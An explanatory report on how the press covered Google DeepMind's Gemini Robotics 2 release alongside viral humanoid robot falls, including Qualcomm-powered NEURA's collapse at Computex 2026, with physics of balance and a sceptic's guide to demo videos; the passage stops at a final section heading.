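# How the press covered Gemini Robotics 2 amid viral humanoid robot failures

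## What Google DeepMind released and showed in July 2026

In the last days of July 2026, two videos of humanoid robots were circulating. These robots have a roughly human shape, usually with two arms, a torso and two legs. One video showed a humanoid with a Qualcomm chip collapsing on stage at Computex, a trade show in Taipei. The other showed a humanoid called Apollo 2 doing household chores under the control of new AI models from Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory. TechRadar's *This hilarious robot collapse reminds me that robot development is nowhere near* compared the two. The collapse had happened earlier, but TechSpot noted that the footage surfaced only some time after the show.

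Google DeepMind announced its Gemini Robotics 2 family of models on 30 July. In the launch post, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, the laboratory's head of robotics mainly claims that the new model controls a humanoid's entire body, including the legs, while earlier models controlled only the upper body for work at a table (Parada, 2026). Google supplies the software and other firms supply the robots, including Apollo 2, from the American company Apptronik.

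### Three models, and who could use them

Many developers of humanoids use one model to move the robot's joints and another to work out what the robot should do next, as SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) explains. A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and instructions in words into motor commands. An embodied reasoning model (ER) interprets the scene, plans the steps of a task and checks progress, leaving the movement to a VLA. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes Google's previous generation of models working together in much the same way, so the arrangement predates the July release.

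The new family has one planner and two VLAs. Confusingly, the larger VLA has the same name as the family.

| Model | Takes in | Puts out | Access at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics 2 (VLA) | Camera images and instructions in words | Motor commands for a whole humanoid or a two-armed robot | Early-access partners, with a waitlist for others |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 (planner) | Text, images, video and audio | Text, including requests to other software | Public preview through the Gemini API and Google AI Studio; private preview on Google's enterprise platform |
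| Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 (VLA) | Text, images and the robot's readings of its own joints | Robot actions as numbers | Trusted testers only |

According to Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), ER 2 is based on Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose Google model, and outputs only text. It therefore cannot move a robot's joints directly, but it can run a robot by calling tools. Hansen and Xu (2026) explain in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that a developer declares a set of tools, which might include a VLA, a navigation program and Google Search, and ER 2 writes a request to whichever one the next step needs. The model card also prohibits using ER 2 for safety-critical work, such as in healthcare or transport.

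Any developer could try ER 2, the planning model, on launch day. To use Gemini Robotics 2, the model that moves the legs, a developer had to be a partner already or join the waitlist on the product page. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* put the number of trusted testers at more than 100. Journalists and rival laboratories outside that group could not test how Gemini Robotics 2 walks a robot through a chore.

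On-Device 2 runs on the robot's own computer, without an internet connection. Parada's introduction moves from a humanoid tidying a room to the remark that this intelligence "can also run locally on-device", and SiliconANGLE took the model to be one for the onboard computers of humanoids. But in the model card, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), Google DeepMind reports evaluating the model mainly on standing, two-armed manipulation and places the risks of whole-body control outside its current scope. The company also lists a known limitation in controlling robots with many independently moving joints. Parada says the model can learn to run an unfamiliar two-armed robot in a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples, but nothing in the launch material shows this quick adaptation together with the walking humanoid.

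### One instruction, from request to shelf

Google's example is the instruction "put the watering can into the green bin in the bottom shelf". Parada says Apollo 2 processes the instruction, walks to a table, picks up the can, takes a few steps to some shelves and places the can in the bin. The Next Web adds that the robot bends down to do so. Parada does not say which model handled each step, so this report assumes the example followed the general workflow that Google describes for developers.

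The robot first receives a request. The Next Web writes that the robot "heard" it, but Parada says only that "we can ask it", which could also mean typing. ER 2, the planner, accepts audio, while the one VLA in the family with a published list of inputs takes text, so a spoken request would most naturally go through ER 2. ER 2 combines the request with live video from the robot's cameras and sends the VLA a first step in text, perhaps "pick up the watering can from the table".

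The VLA then turns that sentence into motion. It takes the text and the current camera images and produces commands for the motors. The robot moves a little, the view changes, and the cycle repeats. *CLIFT* (2026) adapts Google's on-device model to a different humanoid, the Unitree G1. In that setup, the model issues a chunk of actions covering the next 1.6 seconds and plans the next chunk only after the robot has carried out the first. The timing may be different on Apollo 2.

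ER 2 keeps processing video while the robot moves, to check that the can is in the hand before the robot sets off for the shelves. Hansen and Xu describe two abilities it uses for this. Progress classification sorts each video frame into one of five bands, from 0–20% complete to 80–100%. Moment finding picks out the frame in which a critical event occurs, such as the instant to stop pouring coffee. They report 91.3% accuracy for moment finding but only 57.4% for progress classification, though ER 2 still beat the other models in Google's comparison. If the can slips, the planner can order a retry of the failed step instead of restarting the whole chore. The task ends with a last check of the video once the can is in the bin.

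A request this short might not need the planner, since a VLA accepts instructions in words. Parada tells the story while discussing the VLA and does not mention ER 2 there. The planner is useful for longer jobs, which Parada says now take several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions.

### Why walking and bending make the task harder

The first Gemini Robotics models, from March 2025, mostly controlled two arms over a table. Google DeepMind (2025) trained them mainly on data from ALOHA 2, a two-armed research platform, and showed them folding origami and packing a snack into a Ziploc bag. The company said then that it could also specialise the model for Apptronik's Apollo humanoid, but Parada describes the earlier humanoid work as limited to the upper body. Other developers worked with similar setups. *HuGe* (2026), a paper on training humanoids partly from first-person recordings of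 people, reports that VLAs have advanced rapidly on fixed-base arms and can now fold clothes, insert connectors and make coffee.

A robot on a fixed base doesn't have to balance, because the table or floor mounting absorbs the forces its arms produce. If its gripper misses an object by a centimetre, the robot won't fall over. A humanoid has to balance while it works. When it stands still, the point on the floor directly beneath its centre of mass must stay within the area under and between its feet. If a 70 kg robot holds a 2 kg watering can 60 cm in front of its own centre of mass, the combined centre of mass shifts forward by 2 × 60 / 72, or about 1.7 cm. That is tolerable, but outstretched arms and a bent torso weigh far more than the can and shift the centre of mass in the same direction. Each step also takes one foot off the floor, leaving the other to support the whole robot.

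The legs therefore have to adjust to the arms' movements. MindStudio's *Gemini Robotics 2*, a software vendor's retelling of Google's main video, explains that when the robot leans too far forward, the model must command the legs to compensate within a fraction of a second. Leaning also moves the head cameras and shoulders, so the position of the can relative to the hand keeps changing during the reach. Google's product page, which now covers the later Gemini Robotics 2.5, also contrasts reaching from a static position with balancing dynamically while the robot steps, squats and bends.

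It is unclear how much of Apollo 2's balancing the VLA does itself, despite the phrase "from feet to fingertips". In *CLIFT*, the VLA sets target angles for the arms and hands, but only a walking velocity and heading for the lower body. A separate controller, trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward), converts those targets into commands for every joint and keeps the G1 upright. Google's card for On-Device 2 also recommends low-level controllers for balance. Parada does not say whether Apollo 2 has a similar controller. The term "whole-body control", meaning the coordinated control of legs, torso, arms and hands, fits designs with or without one, and a viewer could not tell them apart on video.

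### What the videos contain

Apollo 2 is the robot that walks. Roth's *Google DeepMind’s new AI model can control a robot’s entire body* describes it finding particular items and taking them off a shelf, as well as handling the watering can. WIRED, which saw demonstrations before the release, reports that it tidied shelves with hands from the company Sharpa. Those hands have five fingers and 22 degrees of freedom, and Google uses them in the scenes that need the most dexterity, including sealing a ziplock bag and tying a knot in a rubbish bag. The 2025 models could already seal a bag, having packed a snack into one, but doing it with a humanlike hand is new. Such a hand has many more joints to coordinate than a gripper that only opens and closes.

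Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'* highlighted a robot putting a tape into a boombox and another screwing in a light bulb. Roth and MindStudio both describe a bulb being removed from its socket instead. Google's success rates for the two bulb tasks differ widely, though readers could easily mistake one task for the other.

The Franka Duo has two arms, no legs and a pair of two-fingered grippers. Google shows it packing objects tightly together. It also appears with Apollo 2 in a garage, where Roth says the humanoid instructs it to put tools into a bin. MindStudio adds that each robot runs its own copy of the model and that the first calls on the second after finishing its share of the work. According to Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, Google used a single checkpoint (one saved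 set of trained weights) for the Duo and for Apollo 2 with two different makes of hand. That is a stronger result than doing the same tasks with a separately trained model for each body.

Two further demonstrations use robots other than Apollo 2 and the Duo. In Hansen and Xu's demonstration, ER 2 directs Spot, the four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, to fetch a popcorn snack by calling Spot's existing navigation and arm software. A montage for On-Device 2 shows smaller machines, including one shelving books and another moving a chess piece. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026), a blog post from a vendor of customer-service software, describes the montage as showing autonomous tasks "at various speeds", so viewers can't use it to judge how fast those robots work. Google says the footage in the main video runs in real time, according to Engadget.

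### What a viewer can see, and what rests on Google's word

The robots are visibly slow, and Google acknowledges this. Parada writes that they "have more to advance in movement speed" and treats human-level dexterity as a future goal. The Next Web found that the robots also pause over moves that a person makes without thinking, while Hansen and Xu say that ER 2 removes the jarring pauses for thought between steps. Both accounts can be true if the remaining delays come from the VLA or from cautious movement, but the launch posts do not include a breakdown of the time.

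A viewer can also see the can reach the bin and the bag being tied, but cannot tell from the footage who or what was in control. In teleoperation, a person controls a robot from a distance, either to perform a task or to record training data. An autonomous robot acts without a person controlling its movements during the task. The two can look identical on film. *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can’t multitask* gives the example of Neo, which the company 1X launched as a humanoid ready for the home while a person off to the side was steering it. Google told Engadget that its own robots were "fully autonomous". Nothing in the coverage contradicts this, but the evidence for it is Google's statement, not the footage.

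The project did use teleoperation off camera. WIRED lists it among the sources of training data, which doesn't rule out an autonomous performance afterwards. Hansen and Xu also report tests in which ER 2 gave its instructions to a human operator instead of a VLA, which let them judge the planner separately from the model that moves the robot.

A successful clip also doesn't show how often the robot succeeds. Ars Technica's *The skeptic’s guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026) had warned in June that showing a robot doing a chore does not prove that it can do so reliably and repeatedly. Google published success rates alongside the videos, and these are much better evidence of reliability than the footage.

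Google DeepMind's boldest claim, made on its *Gemini Robotics 2* product page, is that the model can complete a variety of tasks "even if it hasn’t been trained on them before". A video could support that only if viewers knew what the training had contained, and WIRED reports that Google trained the model specifically for the tasks it demonstrated.

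## The humanoid that collapsed on stage at Computex

Google chose which footage of Apollo 2 to publish. The humanoid at Computex failed in front of an audience while an executive from the American chip company Qualcomm was presenting the computer that ran it.

Tom's Hardware's *Qualcomm-powered robot collapses spectacularly on stage during company's keynote* (2026) has the fullest account of the clip. The robot shuffles slowly onto the stage with a glass tray holding a Dragonwing IQ10, the same type of robotics computer that is inside the robot. The executive giving the speech picks up the computer and shows it to the audience, who applaud. The robot turns to face them and stands there while the executive resumes the speech. Seconds later the robot drops, suddenly and noisily, and the executive spins out of the way. The robot lies bent backwards for about a second before one hand rises briefly.

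Stagehands in black threw purple cloth over the robot, and three of them carried it out through a side door. TechSpot (2026) adds that they dropped it on the way. The executive kept talking and finished to applause about when the robot left the stage. InternetUA's *Фіаско у прямому ефірі. Новий гуманоїдний робот Qualcomm впав* (2026) says instead that the team had to break off the presentation.

Reports differ even in how they describe the cloth. Deccan Chronicle's *Humanoid Robot Powered by Qualcomm Collapses on Stage at Computex 2026* calls it a black sheet, while RT en Español's *Fracaso épico* (2026) calls it a black tarpaulin. RT's short text closely follows a French post on X that it embeds, which also mentions a black tarpaulin. Some of the coverage evidently came from other people's captions, which matters when reports disagree about more important details.

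### Whose robot it was

NEURA Robotics, a German company, built the robot. Tom's Hardware calls it the 4NE-1, while TechSpot identifies it as the 4NE1 Gen 3.5, which is 5 feet 9 inches (about 175 cm) tall, can carry 100 kg and runs for six to eight hours on swappable batteries. 凤凰网's *高通回应“NEURA 4NE-1人形机器人倒地* (2026), a Chinese portal's copy of a report by the technology site IT Home, also has "Gen 3.5" and credits it to Tom's Hardware, although the updated Tom's Hardware article doesn't include the generation number. However, Life.ru's *Робот Qualcomm «умер» прямо во время презентации на Computex 2026* (2026) describes the Gen 3.5 as the robot in a separate failed demonstration in Munich, where it reportedly came on stage and did nothing. The exact version is therefore less certain than the maker and model family.

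Qualcomm supplied the computer. On 9 March, it had announced a long-term partnership to combine its Dragonwing processors with NEURA's robots and software (Qualcomm, 2026). The IQ10 on the tray was a reference design, a working system that other manufacturers can build into their own products. Qualcomm (2026) rates it at up to 700 trillion operations per second (TOPS) and lists NEURA among the companies committed to using it.

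Many headlines blurred the two roles. RT en Español called the machine a Qualcomm robot. Hong Kong Commercial Daily (香港商報) did too in *有片丨丟人名場面！高通人形機械人發布會突然倒地 幕布「蓋被子」緊急抬走*, and also took "Dragonwing IQ10" to be the robot's name. TechRadar was more careful, calling it "the Qualcomm-chip-powered robot".

Qualcomm has blamed a "communication glitch" without saying where it occurred, and the location affects how badly the fall reflects on the company. IDC's *Physical AI and Robotics Take Center Stage at Computex Taipei 2026* (2026) summarises Qualcomm's sales pitch that robot makers currently combine parts from dozens of vendors, that any connection between those parts can fail, and that the IQ10 replaces them with one integrated system. Qualcomm also advertises "deterministic control", which means that commands reach the motors within a guaranteed time. The fall directly undercuts that pitch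 if messages went missing inside the IQ10, but it reflects much less on Qualcomm's product if they went missing in NEURA's own electronics or over a radio link to someone offstage.

### From the show in June to the headlines in July

Computex ran from 2 to 5 June, according to Electronics Media's *AAEON Edge AI Solutions COMPUTEX 2026*. The exact day of the fall is less certain. Tom's Hardware's headline and Deccan Chronicle both place it during Qualcomm's keynote, which chief executive Cristiano Amon gave just before the show opened. Keating (2026) dates that speech to 1 June in *Qualcomm Computex 2026 Keynote. Key Takeaways & Full Transcript*.

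A separate forum talk by Nakul Duggal, who runs Qualcomm's robotics business, is a better match for the collapse than Cristiano Amon's keynote. Qualcomm's *Computex 2026 Press Kit* (2026) lists the talk, and Arabian Reseller's *Industry Leaders Highlight Explosive Robotics Growth at COMPUTEX 2026* (2026), a report from Taipei, describes Duggal introducing the IQ10 design there with a live demonstration by a full-sized humanoid that walked on stage. IDC credits the live humanoid to Amon instead. The two presentations are easy to confuse because Amon also showed the IQ10 design at the keynote, as HotHardware's *Qualcomm Unveils Dragonwing IQ10* reports. The published transcript, *Qualcomm CEO Cristiano Amon Unveils AI Future at COMPUTEX Taiwan Keynote Event* (2026), mentions neither a robot walking on stage nor a fall, but the robotics passage has gaps, so the collapse could still have happened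 at the keynote.

Duggal spoke after Deepu Talla of the chip company NVIDIA, which lists Talla's slot as 9:30 to 9:55 a.m. on 2 June. If the forum kept to time, the robot walked on at around 10 a.m. This is an inference from the programme, as no report of the fall names the session. Arabian Reseller and IDC both present the humanoid as a highlight and don't mention a collapse, so either they left the fall out or the robot fell during another appearance.

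The clip then took more than six weeks to reach the news.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 June | Amon gives the keynote |
| 2 June | Duggal's forum session, the likeliest occasion of the fall |
| 5 June | Computex closes |
| 20 July | 香港商報 posts the clip, crediting "the internet" |
| 23 July | The French post calling the robot dead appears on X |
| 25 July | RT en Español reports the fall |
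| 28 July | Life.ru quotes Qualcomm's explanation |
| 30 July | Google DeepMind releases Gemini Robotics 2 |
| 31 July | Tom's Hardware adds Qualcomm's statement to its article; TechSpot also covers the fall |

A reader who saw the clip in late July could easily assume it was new. RT en Español's text doesn't mention Computex or give a date for the demonstration. DoNews' *高通合作机器人演示突发故障后仰倒地*, a Chinese news item, states that the robot fell at Computex on 31 July, eight weeks after the show closed.

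That error most likely came from an AI model using the date of an article as the date of the fall. IT Home's report appeared on 凤凰网 at 9:27 a.m. on 1 August and correctly gave 31 July as the date of the Tom's Hardware article. The DoNews item followed at 9:35 with the same details and the same Chinese wording for "safe collapse", but gave 31 July as the date of the fall. DoNews labels the item as automatically generated by an AI model.

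### Qualcomm's explanation, and which way the robot fell

Qualcomm told several outlets that a brief communication glitch had triggered a fault in the prototype, which started a controlled shutdown. It said the robot then carried out a programmed "safe-collapse", "lowering itself to its knees to protect the environment around it". The company also said that the safety systems had worked as intended and that the incident had produced useful data.

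The footage can't confirm the cause. A lost message leaves no visible trace, and a flat battery, TechRadar's early guess, could have caused a similar drop. The robot's rated running time of six to eight hours makes an empty battery less likely, provided it had been charged. The raised hand is weak evidence against a total loss of power, because an arm that lifts after the impact probably still has a working motor, but the body settling could also have moved it.

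The lowering to the knees is easier to check, but the reports conflict on how the robot fell. Tom's Hardware describes a backbend and TechSpot a robot "folding backwards on itself like a gymnast". Dexter (2026), in *Человекоподобный робот эпично пухнул прямо во время презентации Qualcomm*, also reports that it landed on its back. But InternetUA reports that it fell on its face, as do the Serbian item *Qualcomm humanoidni robot se srušio tokom demonstracije uživo* (2026) and Wojciechowska (2026), in *Potknięcie giganta AI. Lekcja z Computex 2026, która przyspieszy rozwój robotów*, an article for the Polish technology site CHIP.

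The reports that the robot fell backward are better supported than the reports that it fell face-down, because Tom's Hardware and TechSpot each embed the clip and describe the robot's posture in specific terms. The number of reports on each side doesn't settle the question, because some share a source. The three face-down reports give the same details in the same order, including a loud thud, a briefly raised fist and a failure to get up unaided, so they appear to derive from one earlier text. Among the reports of a backward fall, IT Home and Dexter both drew on Tom's Hardware.

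How fast the robot went down is more informative than the direction it fell, because a backward fall doesn't by itself refute Qualcomm's account. A standing robot whose knees bend forward and whose torso then tips back over its heels passes through something like a kneel and ends in something like a backbend.

### Why a humanoid can't simply stop

When an industrial arm on a fixed base develops a fault, its controller can cut the power and clamp the brakes, and the arm stays where it is. An upright humanoid has no equivalent resting state, because its motors hold the knees and hips against gravity while its balance software keeps making small corrections at the ankles. With every joint locked, the robot might stay up on a level floor if it was well balanced at that moment, but a good push would topple it.

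A humanoid robot falls quickly if it stops correcting its balance. A stiff robot of the 4NE1's height can be modelled as a uniform rod, 1.75 m long, pivoting freely at the ankles. In this model, a small lean doubles about every quarter of a second. A robot that starts at rest, leaning one degree, reaches 30 degrees in roughly 1.4 seconds. If it stays rigid all the way down, its head hits the floor at about 7 metres per second.

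This is why a deliberate collapse can be a sensible design. A robot that folds up on the spot endangers people in a smaller area than one that topples over, and its parts fall a shorter distance. Both reduce the risk to anyone standing beside it, as an executive was here.

A communication fault makes the manoeuvre harder to carry out, because the main computer's command to kneel may not reach the joints. Each joint's own controller then needs a stored response, which could be to hold its last position, follow a short programmed movement, or just resist being turned. The last option is simple to provide, because a motor turned from outside acts as a generator, and connecting its wires together makes it resist the motion. A robot braked this way sags without a computer guiding it. Engineers could reasonably call that a designed collapse, though "lowering itself" suggests more control than the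 robot would have.

The speed of the descent would distinguish a drop from a controlled kneel. To kneel, the robot must lower its hips by about the length of its shins, perhaps 45 cm. In free fall that takes 0.3 seconds and ends at about 3 metres per second. A careful descent might take two seconds, at an average of less than a quarter of a metre per second. In video at 30 frames per second, the drop would last around nine frames and the careful descent around sixty. Friction in the gears would slow the drop somewhat, but not enough to make the two hard to tell apart. Anyone with an unedited, full-speed recording could mark the position of the hips in each frame and see whether they kept accelerating or came down at a steady pace.

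The robot's logs would be better still. They should show when the message was lost, the fault code, and whether the software entered its safe-collapse routine before the hips began to move. Current in the knee motors would show whether they were resisting the fall. An accelerometer reads close to zero in free fall and close to 1 g during a slow descent. Any force sensors in the feet would register a sudden loss of load in free fall and a nearly constant load in a slow descent. Qualcomm's statement includes none of these readings.

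Judging by the available descriptions, the robot more likely dropped fast than knelt in a controlled way. Tom's Hardware emphasises how sudden and loud the fall was, and TechSpot compares the robot to someone who had been shot. The shutdown may well have been programmed, and nobody reported an injury. But if the robot had bent gently to its knees over about a second and a half, the executive would have had time to step aside, whereas the clip shows the executive spinning away.

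### How outlets framed the clip

Most of the early coverage treated the fall as comedy. John, writing for the design site Creative Bloq in *This video of an AI robot collapsing mid-presentation gets funnier every time*, compared it to performance art and promised to picture the robot whenever anyone talks about how powerful AI is becoming. Deccan Chronicle reported on the memes and a laughing emoji from Elon Musk, whose company Tesla is developing its own humanoid. Tom's Hardware ranked the clip with the Windows 98 crash during a Bill Gates presentation.

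Three accounts of the same few seconds portrayed the stagehands differently. John described their efforts with the cloth as frantic. Tom's Hardware found them so calm and well prepared that the accident hardly seemed to surprise them. 香港商報 treated the cloth as a cover-up, saying staff threw it over the robot without trying to fix it or explain.

Other writers drew conclusions about AI or the industry. TechSpot treated the collapse as more evidence that nobody need fear a robot takeover, and contrasted the robot's 700 TOPS with its fall. That contrast is funny but not very informative, because processing speed doesn't keep a robot upright if its joints stop receiving commands, and a failed connection reveals little about how well the robot can recognise objects or plan a task. Lâm (2026), in *Robot AI gục ngã ngay trên sân khấu*, went further in a Vietnamese business outlet, presenting the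 fall as exposing the truth behind a trillion-dollar race. One prototype's fall can't support such a broad claim. It does show that this robot couldn't get through a short and presumably rehearsed appearance, and that it failed while standing still, when balancing should be easiest.

Later articles also covered Qualcomm's statement. TechSpot mocked it as corporate spin. Dexter's headline said the company insisted that everything had gone as it should, and the subheading said that the robot simply falls over when it loses its connection. The subheading was blunt but a fair reading of what Qualcomm had described.

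Wojciechowska took the opposite view in CHIP, calling the fall a "valuable lesson" that will speed up work on safer robots and treating the safe-collapse as a sign that the safety systems worked as designed. Yet she also describes the robot crashing face down with a loud bang, and doesn't explain how that fits with it lowering itself to its knees. The lesson is plausible, since engineers do learn from faults they can reproduce. Whether they learned anything from this one depends on what the logs contained and what NEURA or Qualcomm changed afterwards. The article's only evidence on either point is Qualcomm's assurance that the data will help.

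## Earlier viral falls and how roboticists read such videos

Public falls by humanoid robots were already familiar news when the Computex clip spread. Popular Science's *2025 proved humanoid robots are here to stay. And fall down* concluded that billions of dollars of spending had so far mostly produced staged performances, underwhelming demos and "lots of falling". Reporters had also begun to connect the falls. When a Tesla robot fell in December 2025, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough*, recalled a Russian robot's fall a few weeks earlier. When a Chinese robot fell two months later, Tangermann (2026), in *Chinese Humanoid Robot Does a Demon Twist and Faceplants With a Thud*, mentioned both earlier falls. All three falls drew wide coverage, but none of it established why the robots fell.

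### AIdol in Moscow, November 2025

AIdol, a humanoid robot from a Russian start-up of the same name, debuted at a technology conference in Moscow on 11 November 2025. Meduza's *Russia’s AI robot stumbles and falls on its face in debut appearance* (2025) describes it hobbling on stage with two people beside it, to the theme from *Rocky*. It tried to wave to the audience, lost its balance and fell over. Storyboard18 (2025), following the New York Times, gives its height and weight as six feet and 209 pounds (about 183 cm and 95 kg) and adds that it hesitated briefly before pitching forward. Staff rushed to hide it behind black curtains, according to Euronews' *Russia’s first AI-powered humanoid robot AIDOL collapses during its onstage debut* (2025).

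Meduza reported that Vladimir Vitukhin, the company's head, blamed the dark hall and the robot's stereo cameras, which are sensitive to lighting. In Euronews's account he was less definite, telling the Russian outlet RBK that the cause could have been poor lighting or a malfunction. Storyboard18 reported that the organisers blamed lighting and calibration.

The lighting explanation is possible but incomplete. A humanoid can stand and wave without camera images, because an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which senses rotation and acceleration, lets it track its tilt, and other sensors measure its joint angles. A dark hall would matter if AIdol's software also used camera images for balance, but none of these reports establishes that it did. Meduza mentions another possible cause. Before the show, Alexey Yuzhakov, who heads Russia's National Technological Coalition, had warned that the developers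 had invested little in the robot's walking. AIdol later returned to the stage and stayed on its feet, but it had help, so the second appearance doesn't show whether lighting caused the fall.

The company told reporters it was "a bit puzzled" by the worldwide reaction to a fall by a robot from a self-funded team of 14. Semafor's *Russian robot’s viral tumble shows messy reality of humanoids* (2025) was sympathetic, arguing that the video had overshadowed a "still impressive achievement".

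### Optimus in Miami, December 2025

Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, fell at the company's Miami showroom during an event on 6 and 7 December. Tesla had invited the public to see how its cars and robots perceive the world (*The Future of Autonomy Visualized*, 2025). In a video posted to Reddit, the robot, which was handing out bottles of water, knocks some over, raises both hands towards its head and falls backwards.

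Many viewers thought the gesture looked like a person pulling off a virtual-reality headset, which operators often wear to control a robot remotely. SlashGear's *Tesla Robot Takes A Tumble After Teleoperator Crashes Out* quotes a post saying the clip "clearly" showed this. Notebookcheck considered remote control likely and suggested the sudden arm movement had shifted the robot's weight and tipped it over. Quiroz-Gutierrez called the headset theory speculation and said the cause was unknown. Tesla didn't immediately respond to a request for comment.

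The theory has some circumstantial support, since people remotely controlled some of the Optimus robots at a Tesla event in 2024. Elon Musk's statement "AI, not tele-operated", which SlashGear contrasts with the Miami clip, doesn't refute the theory, because he wrote it in October about a video of Optimus practising martial arts.

Other explanations fit the footage. Tesla has trained its robots with workers wearing headsets, so an autonomous Optimus could conceivably have copied a movement from the end of a recording session, if engineers had left it in the training data. The two accounts also differ on the order of events. In Quiroz-Gutierrez's account, the robot knocks over the bottles and then raises its hands, which would also fit an operator clutching their head in dismay. In Notebookcheck's account, the headset gesture knocks the bottles over.

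Proof that someone was operating Optimus remotely wouldn't fully explain its fall. A two-legged robot under remote control normally still balances itself, because a person at a distance can't correct its ankles quickly enough. Its balance software should be able to cope with a quick arm movement. The video doesn't show who was controlling Optimus or why it fell.

### IRON in Shenzhen, January 2026

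The Chinese carmaker XPeng showed its humanoid, IRON, at a shopping mall in Shenzhen on 31 January 2026. According to *China’s Xpeng humanoid robot faceplants during public debut* (Ngo, 2026), the robot walked to the centre of the stage, turned to face the crowd, lifted an arm and lost its balance. It had already walked several times that day without incident.

As with the Computex clip, writers disagreed about what the footage showed. Ngo writes that IRON tumbled forward, while Stuff (2026) describes it dropping backwards "as though it suffers a loss of power". Tangermann describes its back twisting unnaturally before it lands on its face. These may be different moments of one fall, with the torso arching back before the robot went over. But the accounts point to different causes, since a robot without power goes limp, while a twisting back suggests that its motors were still working and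 had received bad commands.

XPeng's chief executive, He Xiaopeng, compared the fall to toddlers learning to walk, and the reports include no technical explanation from him. Tangermann reports that the robot appeared strapped to a frame the next day. XPeng had hoped to begin mass production before the end of 2026, but TechNode's *XPeng plans January production of IRON humanoid robot* (2026) puts the start of hardware production in January 2027.

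### What can make a humanoid fall

The possible causes fall into five broad groups, and engineers would need different records to identify each.

| Source of the fault | What goes wrong | Records that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Balance control | The software responds wrongly or too late to a lean, slip, trip or push | Measured tilt, joint commands and forces at the feet |
| Hardware | A motor, joint or sensor breaks, overheats or gives false readings | Fault codes, temperatures and an inspection of the parts |
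| Power | The motors receive too little current or none | Battery voltage and motor current |
| Communications | Commands or sensor readings arrive late or not at all | The times at which messages left and arrived |
| Operator | A person gives an unsafe command, often with a poor view | The operator's commands and camera feed |

An audience can't see some of these faults. In *Humanoid Hanoi* (2026), an experiment in which a humanoid restacked boxes, one failure began with a faulty IMU that degraded the robot's walking, and another trial ended when hot motors forced a reset. *Team Northeastern's Approach to ANA XPRIZE Avatar Final Testing* (2023) describes a competition for remote-controlled robots where another team's robot flipped over because its operator was reversing and didn't know there were boulders behind it, though a spectator could easily have blamed the robot's balance.

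A fault in one group often causes a fall only because of a weakness in another. In *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025), researchers cut a humanoid's motor torque to zero for half a second to imitate a power failure, and the robot recovered its balance. A robot with worse balance software might have fallen, and it would be fair to blame either the power or the software.

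In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) used experiments on real robots to identify six factors in falls: sensor noise, outside forces, slips, trips, delays, and differences between the robot's actual behaviour and the model behind its controller. They report that real falls typically involve several of these at once, so they combined up to three in each simulated fall when training a robot to protect itself.

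The delays they simulated lasted up to 200 milliseconds, or about six frames of ordinary video. In that time, a small lean in a stiff robot as tall as the one at Computex could grow by around three-quarters, and a viewer would see only the robot losing its balance. Other faults develop too slowly to show in a short clip. *Fall Prediction for Bipedal Robots* (2023) distinguishes between abrupt, gradual and intermittent faults, and either of the last two could begin long before anyone starts filming.

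Viewers can usually identify how the robot failed. *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on simulated robots and used other AI agents to label the failures. One robot fell while carrying milk, and its label combines the stage of the task with "loss of balance". "Loss of balance" would describe the falls of AIdol, Optimus and IRON equally well, but it doesn't explain what caused them.

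Engineers can explain more about a fall when they have the robot's data and can rerun the course. In *Deploying the NASA Valkyrie Humanoid for IED Response*, Jorgensen, Lanighan and colleagues (2019) tested a humanoid in 33 timed runs of bomb-disposal tasks, and it fell in ten of them. They attributed four of those falls to toes catching on cinder blocks and two to drift in the robot's estimate of its own position and motion.

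### The sceptic's guide

Ars Technica published Jeremy Hsu's guide to viral humanoid videos on 5 June 2026, weeks before the Computex collapse became news. Hsu mainly warned readers about impressive videos and gave them several things to check.

Dipam Patel, a doctoral researcher at Purdue University, first considers who is controlling the robot. Many demonstrations still depend on teleoperation, and Patel advises taking them with "a very big pinch of salt" unless a company or research paper explicitly describes the robot as completely autonomous. Viewers still have to decide whether to believe such a statement. Google made one about its July videos.

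Patel also asks whether the robot is working in a new environment or the one where it learned the task. Success in a new environment is much more impressive because it shows that the skill doesn't depend on one particular table or room.

Patel's other check is playback speed, since robots are usually slow, for safety and other reasons. Hsu says a video played at four times normal speed could mean the robot takes four times as long as a person. That holds only if the sped-up robot appears to work at a human pace, and if it still looks slow, the gap is larger.

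Sergey Levine, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and cofounder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, doubts that any single demonstration can show how well a robot generalises. He asks whether a robot that pours a glass of wine on camera can also pour from any bottle into any glass in any environment, which he considers much harder than doing a backflip in one stage demo. He says the real measure is "quantitative, large-scale evaluations" in real-world environments.

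The guide also distinguishes between entertainment videos, polished advertisements for customers and investors, and videos that show how a robot trains. The training videos include the robot's mistakes, which makes them more informative.

Jonathan Hurst, a robotics researcher at Oregon State University, warns that when a humanoid dances, people assume it can do everything a person who dances can do, whereas a robot arm doing the same dance just looks "cool". Hurst accuses many start-ups of exploiting this assumption to raise money. As a cofounder of Agility Robotics, which makes two-legged robots, Hurst competes with some of them, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. A robot might have learned only the dance, while a person who can dance can almost certainly also open a door and carry a tray.

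A humanoid's shape can also make a fall look more serious than it is. A person who collapses while standing still is seriously unwell, but a robot that does the same may only have a loose connector.

IRON's lifelike shape and gait had made people doubt that it was a robot, so He Xiaopeng cut open its outer layer at a demonstration in November 2025 to prove that nobody was inside. According to TechNode (2026), an XPeng vice president said the fall in Shenzhen had eased the remaining suspicion. The toddler comparison is also misleading, because toddlers get better at walking by practising, while a robot that falls will fall the same way again unless engineers or further training change something.

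### Asking the same questions of a fall

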